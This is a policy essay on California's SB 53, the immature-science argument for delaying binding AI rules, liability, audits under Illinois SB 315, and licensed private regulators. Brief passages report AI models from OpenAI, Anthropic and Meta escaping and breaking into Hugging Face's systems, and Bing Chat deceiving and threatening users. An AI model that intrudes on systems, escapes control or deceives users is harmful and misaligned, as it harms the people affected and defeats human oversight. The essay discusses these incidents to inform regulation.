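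All of this describes the frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so it is a baseline and can't yet be used to judge the law's influence. Some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. The law could directly improve this because it requires a published reason for each material change.

### Learning between firms and public pressure

Supporters of disclosure expected companies to learn from each other's frameworks. The gap between 18% and 51% shows that companies had plenty to learn, but most still had not learned it more than a year after they began publishing frameworks under the 2024 Seoul commitments. They may have needed more time, or they may have read their competitors' stronger promises and seen no reason to match them.

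AI developers were becoming less open about their models in general before the law took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, is the third edition of an academic project that scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the comparison is imperfect because new questions and newly included companies may account for part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The Frontier Model Forum members the index covered scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

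That would limit what public pressure can do. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. They did so even though observers could see it happening. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, publication let an outside group compare the release with the framework, as disclosure is supposed to do. OpenAI then had to explain itself in public, though nothing in Nolan's account suggests that it added the disputed safeguards.

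Disclosure has worked better in some other industries. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule required them to report contaminants and violations to customers each year. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their total violations by an estimated 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

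The Massachusetts result is only partly encouraging for AI, because it is evidence for disclosure combined with standards. The water suppliers were reporting violations of limits that a regulator had already set, so customers could see at once that something was wrong. A reader of a system card has to decide alone whether a given uplift is acceptable. The water customers were also the people at risk, whereas the people most at risk from an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model and so can't respond by switching to a competitor.

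A better-known example has held up less well. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness to the hygiene grades posted in Los Angeles restaurants. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho and colleagues, 2019) used better data and methods and found that the result no longer held. Even in that case, government inspectors awarded the grades, whereas under SB 53 developers mostly assess themselves.

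### Evidence for lawmakers

Anthropic also expected lawmakers to learn from disclosures whether they needed to go further. SB 53 gives them a way to do this, but it is slow. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office may pass individual reports to the legislature in the meantime, so lawmakers could know more than the public.

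The evidence that most visibly influenced the debate in 2026 came from outside this channel. Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later admitted that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web. The episode supports Anthropic's general point that facts about incidents can change what governments are willing to do. But these facts emerged because a victim noticed the attack and several companies chose to speak. Other developers' silence shows very little about what has happened at those companies.

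### A floor with four gaps

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has pointed to four gaps in disclosure laws: verification, standards, updating and emergency powers. The text of SB 53 shows all four to some degree. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to use any. The law sets no minimum standard for the developer's framework. A state department reviews the law's main definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. SB 53 itself also gives no official the power to halt a release that looks dangerous, even if the developer has truthfully reported that the model is likely to help people build weapons.

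California has started on verification with two laws on who may audit AI companies, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Auditors will have to register from 2029 and stay independent of the companies they examine. The laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor.

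Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from experts after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 cites it in its findings. The report concluded that transparency alone is insufficient and that outsiders need to be able to verify companies' claims. The legislature followed its advice on incident reporting and whistleblowers but did not require outside assessment.

The law's defenders reply that they meant disclosure as a minimum. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that it was meaningful and that the governor would sign it, but that he did not consider the work finished. This is a fair answer to critics who wanted the law to do more than require disclosure, but a weaker one to the Hugging Face attack, where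 the law fell short on disclosure itself.

Newsom too has begun to treat the law as a minimum. Nine days after signing the audit laws, he ordered a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety rules. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents as next steps towards mandatory standards. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

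## The objection that binding rules are put off without end

The immature-science argument includes no condition for ending the wait for binding rules. Critics have objected since 2024 that such an open-ended delay suits the companies that would have to obey the rules, and that it fits badly with those companies' own warnings. California moved towards mandatory standards in November 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company that summer, but nobody could have worked out from the argument that the time had come.

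### No date, no test and no judge

A delay justified by immature science can end only if someone knows what maturity would look like and has the job of announcing it. In Anthropic's (2024) letter to Governor Newsom, Amodei gave two to three years as the earliest that prescriptive rules might make sense, not as a deadline. He named no result that would count as maturity, such as independent laboratories agreeing on a model's score, and no official to decide whether the field had reached it. Since Anthropic also argues that tests become outdated within months, people could truthfully call the science immature in any year of fast progress.

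Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, find the same gap in a wider movement. A 2024 article by 17 researchers called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence and proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague", because existing work arguably meets them already. For example, a public database of AI risks appeared before the article did. If nobody can tell whether a milestone has been reached, opponents of a rule can always say that it hasn't.

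People who may never want the rule can use the same reasoning. The day after Amodei wrote in his letter that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto, arguing that the bill's requirements were "premature". If both had said what evidence would change their minds, Newsom could have distinguished a request to wait from outright opposition.

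A good test of maturity is hard to write, as Anthropic found when it defined its automated-research threshold three times in five months. But a legislature needs no science to set a date for reconsidering the question.

### Who produces the evidence

Many of the people best able to judge whether the science has matured work for developers or depend on them for access. Bengio and colleagues note that much of what developers know about their products remains proprietary and that commercial considerations make it hard for developers to share their risk assessments.

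Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a web-browsing chatbot that Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it, so other researchers couldn't learn from them.

Casper and colleagues think the bias extends to academic research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A study they cite found that a large majority of computer-science faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. They also report that the article on milestones had 17 authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that it didn't list. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without saying what they were.

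*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) partly counts against this. The researchers analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities, individuals and others sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. So industry doesn't seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies, at least in written comments. But the researchers counted who cited evidence, and a university can cite only published work. Regulators need test results to judge whether a filter works, and often only the developer has them.

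Government testers and independent researchers, not only companies, describe the science as immature. But companies control much of the evidence that could show it had matured.

### Expecting misuse soon and asking to wait

Amodei thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, yet in the same letter he advised against prescribing safeguards too early. Readers of the forum LessWrong had already raised a similar objection to Anthropic's July letter. One commenter on a post there, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024), argued that if AI as capable as people was two or three years away, governments had to start building institutions at once, because that would take another two or three years.

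If best practice took until August 2026 or August 2027 to settle, as Amodei estimated, and the state only then began to set up an agency, it would be ready to enforce rules between August 2028 and August 2030. That is at least a year after the period in which he thought serious misuse might become possible.

The post concentrates on Anthropic's proposal to replace prevention with liability. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer over a grossly inadequate testing plan before anyone was hurt. The author called this power the bill's main way of preventing catastrophes, but admitted that the state might also use it to impose unjustified costs, and that it was extremely unclear whether it would bring the benefit. Early lawsuits, reproducible test plans and broad whistleblower protection make most sense when a disaster can't be undone, and Anthropic (2024) had asked legislators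 to cut back all three.

Another commenter used numbers to show the weakness of liability. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to be careful. But in a $400 billion catastrophe, it could pay for at most 1.25% of the damage. Someone suggested compulsory insurance instead, but that works only if insurers can price the risk, which requires some of the missing measurements.

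Amodei's two positions don't strictly contradict each other. He could believe that the danger was near and still doubt that a Californian agency would choose the right filter, because people can know a danger is urgent without knowing which filter works. The objection is stronger on preparation. Even without a validated test, the state can hire people able to read a safety framework, but Anthropic had asked legislators to drop the new agency that would have hired them.

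### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies ran against regulation. They quote three arguments that the evidence doesn't yet justify action and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

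The history of tobacco regulation supports this objection. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 after a public relations adviser persuaded them that funding science would create more doubt than avoiding it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned, that the companies' own research had confirmed the harm. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The first federal rule came in 1966 and required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

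The similar wording in the three quotations proves little by itself, because people also say that evidence is insufficient when that is true. The tobacco companies denied a risk they had measured, whereas Anthropic publicises a risk that nobody has measured well and has asked for laws about it. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and they point out that many have called for transparency. Smoking also killed people steadily enough for statisticians to count the deaths caused by delay, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened.

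The warning label is a closer parallel than the deception. It was a disclosure rule, and the companies lobbied for its weak wording and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Bommasani and colleagues write that weaker federal regulation then overrode stronger efforts by the states. A federal AI law that required only disclosure and barred states from going further could do the same, even if its supporters meant it as a first step.

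### Turning the burden of proof around

Anthropic treated ignorance as a reason not to prescribe safeguards. It is also a reason not to release a model, because a developer that can't measure a risk can't show that it is low. The version of SB 1047 quoted in the LessWrong post required developers to identify test results sufficient to give reasonable assurance of safety. If no known result is sufficient, no developer can give that assurance. Anthropic concluded that the requirement was premature, but a critic could just as well conclude that it was too early to release the model.

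The choice between these conclusions depends on who should bear the consequences of not knowing. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the precautionary principle as requiring people who promote a technology to provide evidence that its benefits justify its spread. The study examined policy reports from American states and found that they hardly discussed slowing or refusing AI, and that industry had a disproportionate voice on the committees behind them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes a narrower version of the principle from aircraft certification, in which whoever deploys a system must keep showing that the evidence for it still holds.

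A few years without a disaster don't show that binding rules are unnecessary. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% a year, three years would pass without one about 86% of the time.

Taken literally, however, this argument would stop almost everything. A law that required developers to prove an uplift below ten percentage points would have kept the leading models of mid-2025 off the market, because the trial by Hong and colleagues couldn't quite rule out a larger one. Everyone who used those models for ordinary work would have had to do without them. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced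 AI because there is no past data to calibrate them. That is a fair objection to the estimates, but the lack of data doesn't justify assuming that the risk is small either.

The argument is more convincing for individual safeguards than for whole releases. The filters that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in effect put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to leave them off. If the filters were unnecessary, they wasted some computing power and annoyed some users. A mistaken ban on releasing the model would have done far more harm. A legislature could reasonably make developers prove that a minor precaution is unnecessary, while requiring the state to justify a drastic one.

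### Early mistakes and early omissions

Anthropic's main reply to the charge of delay is that a bad rule stays in force and turns people against later ones. But a missing rule can have lasting effects too. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers wrote its basic protocols for a small group who trusted each other. Researchers warned about weak security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student's program infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers dealt with individual incidents rather than the design, and by the time the network was commercial, its flaws were very hard to remove. So the difficulty of correcting early choices is not by itself a reason to wait.

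The LessWrong post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* complains that Anthropic's warnings about overregulation, such as its prediction of a backlash, make measures that will probably become necessary seem less acceptable. Amodei later said that disclosure had felt like all that was possible. If the post is right, Anthropic's own warnings may have helped limit what was possible, though no one has measured their influence.

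A better reply is that requiring disclosure is already a form of action. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while other AI companies opposed it, and wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Casper and colleagues would accept part of this defence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They argue that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence.

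Companies disclose too little when disclosure is voluntary. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers, since a plaintiff could later use the document in court. A company required by law to assess and report its risks can no longer protect itself by leaving them unrecorded.

By this standard SB 53 is a start rather than a delaying tactic, because it includes several of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. It covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection, for example, but leaves out other measures. In February 2025 none of the seven governments they reviewed fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, a measure close to one Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. The deferral objection is therefore a weak reason to oppose a disclosure law but a much stronger reason not to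 stop at one. Anthropic began asking for more than disclosure in June 2026, but it did so by its own choice, not because a test in its original argument required it.

### Critics who think disclosure already goes too far

Some people object to SB 53 for the opposite reason. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies saw it as the first step towards onerous regulation. OpenAI warned legislators that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) seemed a simple requirement to avoid harming the environment when it began in 1970, but critics blame it for years of lawsuits that delay construction. A policy analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

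The comparison with CEQA is weak so far. SB 53 does not require developers to get a permit, and only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalty. The complaint about paperwork is accurate, but it would count against any duty that applies before harm occurs, including the duty to keep aircraft maintenance records.

The opponents were right that more rules would follow, beginning with the two audit laws. Casper and colleagues had already replied to this worry that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. In California, though, much of the persuasion came from the Hugging Face attack rather than from the law's own reports, and even OpenAI later asked for a stronger law.

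Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, wants regulators to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He also wants laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and to fund research into whether they work. His examples of rules without evidence are mostly about everyday products, such as bills that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are using AI. Requiring proof first suits those rules well, but proof of a catastrophic risk is much harder to get in time, because the most convincing proof would be the catastrophe itself.

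### What waiting could cost

A simple model shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. It adds time to the earlier comparison and separates the cost of complying with a rule from the cost of getting it wrong. Suppose that a legislature can pass a rule now or wait *T* years and then pass one that works. If it acts now, developers pay a compliance cost *C*. With probability *q* the rule works and removes a share *r* of the risk. Otherwise it does no good, stays in force and costs a further *K* in wasted effort and lock-in. A catastrophe has a yearly probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Waiting is better if

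*C* + (1 − *q*)*K* > *q* · *r* · *p* · *L* · *T*.

The left side is the expected cost of acting now, and the right side is the expected harm that an early rule would prevent. These values are illustrative, not estimates: *L* = $100 billion, *p* = 0.5%, *r* = 0.3, *q* = 0.4, *T* = 3 years, *C* = $0.05 billion and *K* = $0.3 billion. Acting now costs 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.3 = $0.23 billion. Waiting costs 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.005 × 100 × 3 = $0.18 billion, so waiting is slightly better. If *p* doubles to 1%, waiting costs $0.36 billion and the legislature should act.

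The table shows how far each value would have to move, with the others unchanged, before acting became the better choice.

| Quantity | Value used | Acting is better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe, *p* | 0.5% | above 0.64% |
| Chance that the rule works, *q* | 0.40 | above 0.47 |
| Share of risk removed, *r* | 0.30 | above 0.38 |
| Loss, *L* | $100 billion | above $128 billion |
| Length of the wait, *T* | 3 years | above 3.8 years |
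| Cost of a bad rule, *K* | $0.3 billion | below $0.22 billion |

Nobody can currently measure *p* to within a factor of two, so two careful people could use this model and reach opposite conclusions. With the $400 billion catastrophe from the LessWrong comment, waiting costs about three times as much as acting. Someone who fears that rules will stifle the industry would choose a much higher *C*, and if *C* were $0.5 billion, waiting would be right unless *p* exceeded about 1.9%. The sunset clauses proposed by Frazier, a sceptic of regulation, would lower *K* and so could strengthen the case for acting early.

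Critics object that a recommendation to wait until the science matures sets no end date. In the model, this leaves *T* without a value, so the model can't show that the wait is justified. Each extra year adds $0.06 billion to the cost of waiting, so with these values a three-year wait is justified and a four-year wait is not. If the danger grows over time, the first year of waiting costs less than the third, which favours a short delay with a fixed end.

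The model's assumption that the legislature will know the right rule after *T* years also favors waiting. If nobody does the research in the meantime, the legislature will face the same choice again, with the same chance of getting it wrong.

### Whether aviation and drug laws waited

Amodei gave aerospace as an example of a mature industry, but the United States began regulating it before it matured. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight, creating a branch of the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Congress passed new aviation laws in 1938 and 1958, so the first arrangements didn't become permanent. Regulators could learn from crashes, which were common enough to study and rarely killed many people at once. An AI catastrophe might not be preceded by a similar series of smaller failures, although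 near misses could partly replace them if companies had to report them.

American drug law first regulated what companies said about their drugs. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts that a 1906 law banned the sale of misbranded drugs across state lines, and a 1912 amendment banned false claims about what they could cure. Neither required companies to show that their drugs were safe. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibiotic in a poisonous liquid related to antifreeze, and 105 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to establish safety before selling a new drug. The law had relied on disclosure for 32 years, and the deaths, rather than better science, led Congress to go further.

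Congress didn't wait for an official method before passing the 1938 law either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its first guidance to industry, on judging the toxicity of chemicals in food, in 1949, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, later caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. After that, in 1962, Congress required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. *Orphans in the Market* describes the required trials as rigorous but costly, and notes that the FDA had to weigh the risk of approving unsafe drugs against the risk of delaying drugs that could save lives.

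The same history gives some support to Anthropic's worry about lock-in. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that lawmakers acting in a crisis made animal testing the standard in 1938 and 1962, and that drug development has been inefficient ever since. Thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the tests Congress strengthened in response to the drug could have missed the harm.

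Yet Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market before the 1962 law. The 1938 law required the company to show that its drug was safe, so she could refuse approval without proving that it was harmful. The prescribed tests were poor and remained in use for decades, but putting the burden of proof on the company worked even though the science was immature.

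## Legal duties that need less settled science than technical rules do

A legislature could hold AI developers responsible for a result or a process and let them choose the tests and filters, much as the 1938 law did with drug companies. Anthropic suggested several such duties in 2024, and Illinois has since enacted one of them, a yearly outside audit.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of wording a legal duty. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. A camera can enforce the limit, while somebody has to decide case by case what speed was reasonable. But the principle still makes sense on an icy road, which the people who set the limit didn't have in mind.

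One proposal is for governments to start with binding principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and probably move towards rules as knowledge improves. Until then, regulators and outside assessors would have to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and the state would urgently need to build expertise.

Their chapter appeared in the same month as Anthropic's letter to Buffy Wicks and starts from much the same premises: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators have limited expertise. Schuett and colleagues also assume, as Anthropic did, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. But they conclude that the state should supervise what developers do, whereas Anthropic wanted the state to leave the content of frameworks alone unless a catastrophe was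 imminent or had happened.

They differ mainly in one further assumption, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since an examiner can often mark an essay she could not have written. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol also supports it, because METR reached a usable judgement without a figure it trusted, though a regulator would need at least as much access to the developer's information as METR had. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, and they accept that more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

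The history of nuclear power supports caution about early rules. American regulators first imposed specific requirements on power plants, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed overly burdensome. From the 1990s, regulators moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, so they have more reason to be careful about prescribing detailed rules.

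The duties in the table all leave the technical method open, at least in the statute.

| Duty | What the state must know first | Who judges whether safety is adequate | When penalties can come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Very little | A court | After a catastrophe |
| Performance standard | Roughly how much risk is too much | The developer, then an agency or court | Before or after harm |
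| Management-based rule | What a competent process looks like | The developer, within a process that inspectors check | Before harm |
| Audit of adherence | How to compare conduct with a document | The developer | Before harm |
| Audit of adequacy | Who is competent to assess a safety case | An auditor | Before harm |
| Licensed private regulator | What outcome it wants and whether the regulator delivers it | The private regulator, under government supervision | Before harm |

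### Liability and the quality of a framework

In July 2024, Anthropic proposed that the quality of a developer's framework should count in deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care" if its model contributed to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The developer would share liability if its framework fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

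Anthropic argued that AI developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable steps against it. It contrasted them with laptop manufacturers, who have no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack. A developer can in principle train a model to refuse. Published frameworks would show what each company believed reasonable care involved, and the standard would change as the real threats became clearer.

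The proposal suits an immature science because no official has to guess which safeguards will work. Anthropic also expected it to appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in and accept the consequences if they were wrong.

A court would still have to compare the framework with best practice, which Anthropic described in the same letter as a matter of original research. Hindsight would help because the court would know which attack had happened and which safeguard had failed, but it might also make an unlucky developer look careless.

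Liability gives too weak an incentive when the loss exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *d*. The catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, the developer could pay at most *A*, and the victims would win in court with probability *s*. Society gains *d* · *L* from the safeguard, but if *A* is smaller than *L*, the developer's expected saving is only

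*d* · *s* · *A*.

With illustrative values of *d* = 0.1 percentage points, *L* = $100 billion, *A* = $20 billion and *s* = 0.5, the safeguard is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the developer. A developer that cared only about money would therefore refuse to spend $11 million on it. If the loss were $500 million instead, the developer could pay in full and the safeguard would save it half of what society gains, so liability works best for the smallest catastrophes it covers.

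The chance of winning, *s*, could be low because causation is hard to prove. In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that novices with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If the same ratio held for real attacks, about 10 of every 14 successful attackers who used a model would have succeeded without it, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one case would be 29%. American civil courts generally require proof that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which on statistics alone means a ratio above 2. The trial's range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes values on both sides of 2, so the trial couldn't settle the question for a jury.

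The attacker's chat logs might be much better evidence. But someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer leaves no logs with the developer, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. Under Anthropic's phrase "materially contributed", victims may not have to prove that the attack would otherwise have failed. However, the phrase applies to the defect in the framework, so they would have to connect that defect to the attack as well as show that the model helped.

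### "Reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk"

The original SB 1047 required enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred. By August 2024, "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

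These phrases differ in whom they disadvantage when the science is uncertain. In the running example, nobody knows how well the uplift result applies to a real attack. If the law required reasonable assurance, the developer would struggle to give it, so the release would probably be unlawful even if the model was harmless. Under a ban on unreasonable risk, the state would have to show that the leaky filter left too much danger, so the same uncertainty would help the developer. A duty of reasonable care concerns conduct, so the court would ask what a careful company would have done with such an uncertain result.

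Critics usually object that such phrases give power to officials. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that SB 1047's proposed agency would have "very wide latitude" and might harm developers and startups, depending on the agency's opinions or political agenda. Schuett and colleagues also list bias and arbitrariness among the risks of principles. They add that companies may do too much or too little depending on how much risk they accept, so under the same law a cautious developer might hold back a harmless model while a bolder one might release a dangerous model.

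Defenders of these standards can reply that courts routinely apply similar ones. Juries decide whether drivers and doctors took reasonable care, and British financial firms must show that they treat customers fairly. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) similarly describes how judges, juries and specialised regulators decide whether a practice is discriminatory by drawing on legislation and past cases, with statistics as only part of the evidence.

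But courts manage partly because they have seen many similar accidents. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Under that test, a developer would be negligent for omitting a $50 million safeguard against a $100 billion catastrophe if the safeguard would have lowered the probability by more than 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction for a frontier model, and there are no past AI catastrophes to compare it with.

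A court could still find a release unreasonable, under almost any estimate of the danger, if the developer ran no biological tests or switched off a working filter to save a few per cent on computing. Courts can therefore use a performance standard to identify gross failures while the science is immature, but they can't reliably use it to distinguish a good filter from a slightly inadequate one. A judge who tried to make that distinction would be making policy.

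### Duties to manage risk

Coglianese and Lazer recommended management-based rules when the state can neither measure results well nor prescribe one method, as is true of much of frontier AI. Their weakness is that a company can follow the required process and learn little from it. Hadfield and Clark give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts, document its work and employ competent staff. The business chooses the objectives and all the technical details. Hadfield and Clark think these controls are important but leave open what counts as an acceptable risk and how to measure it.

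That criticism is right about technical safety but less convincing about governance. Most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored lacked any commitment to internal audit, and a legislature could require internal audits now without knowing how to measure uplift. A management rule could also require the developer in the example to record who approved the release, what the red team found, and why the remaining risk seemed acceptable. The developer might still release the model, but a named executive would have to defend the decision to an inspector who had seen the evidence.

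### Auditing promises and auditing safety

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers in this way. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) presents the audits as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to verification.

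The auditor mostly has to verify that the developer did what it said it would do. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires the developer to write a framework and comply with it, in terms close to SB 53's, but sets no minimum level of safety. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would similarly have made auditors check whether a developer had complied with its own protocol.

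The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen on site and forbid copying or notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must also send the redacted copy to the state. A developer that fails to arrange an audit or breaks its framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

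Of the two developers with the same model and the same leaky filter, the one with the undemanding framework would get a clean report as long as its management had approved the release. The other had promised "robust safeguards", so the auditor would have to decide whether its filter was robust. The audit would therefore make false claims harder to hide, but the developer with the weaker promise would still do better.

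An audit of adequacy would assess whether either release was safe enough. That requires some of the knowledge that is still missing, but an auditor can find serious faults without a defined passing score. An outside expert could have told Anthropic that the tests it judged inadequate in its own 2024 review were too weak to support a claim of safety, whatever the model scored.

SB 1047 came closer to this kind of audit. Anthropic noted in August 2024 that auditors would measure compliance with the whole bill, including its reasonable-care language. Developers would have had to undergo the audits but not adopt the recommendations. Amodei thought the arrangement might produce clear standards and a healthy auditing profession, but that if the state handled it badly, it might draw audits away from the core of safety. Illinois required less of its auditors. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois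 lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

The Illinois audit has weaknesses even as a check on whether developers keep their promises. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act bans financial interests between the two and fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but barely exist for AI safety. A yearly audit may find a breach only months after the developer has released the model. California has the opposite gap, with rules for auditors but no duty to hire one.

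### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, want private organisations to do more than audit. Anthropic linked to their paper when it suggested private regulators in an August 2024 letter. In their proposed "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one. The regulator devises the technical requirements, monitors the developer and can impose fines if the government authorises it to.

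Developers may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government checks their results and can suspend or revoke their licences, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark hope this system will attract investment in better ways to test and control AI. They also think it is more democratic than leaving the details to industry standards bodies, whose engineers mostly work for the companies concerned, because elected governments would still decide how much safety the public should get.

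Under one proposal for biological weapons, the government would first announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and when developers would have to hire one. An expert group would then judge each applicant against a general principle, roughly that its methods should give high confidence that skilled attackers cannot use a model to make certain toxins more easily. The group would decide what "high confidence" meant, reassess the licensed companies often at first, and add more detailed requirements or measurements as it learned.

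This design answers the worry about lock-in better than a single state agency would, because several regulators could try different methods at once and a mistake by one would affect only its own customers. But it works only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. For self-driving cars, the government could compare accident rates, but for biological weapons it would have to rely on the expert group's judgement.

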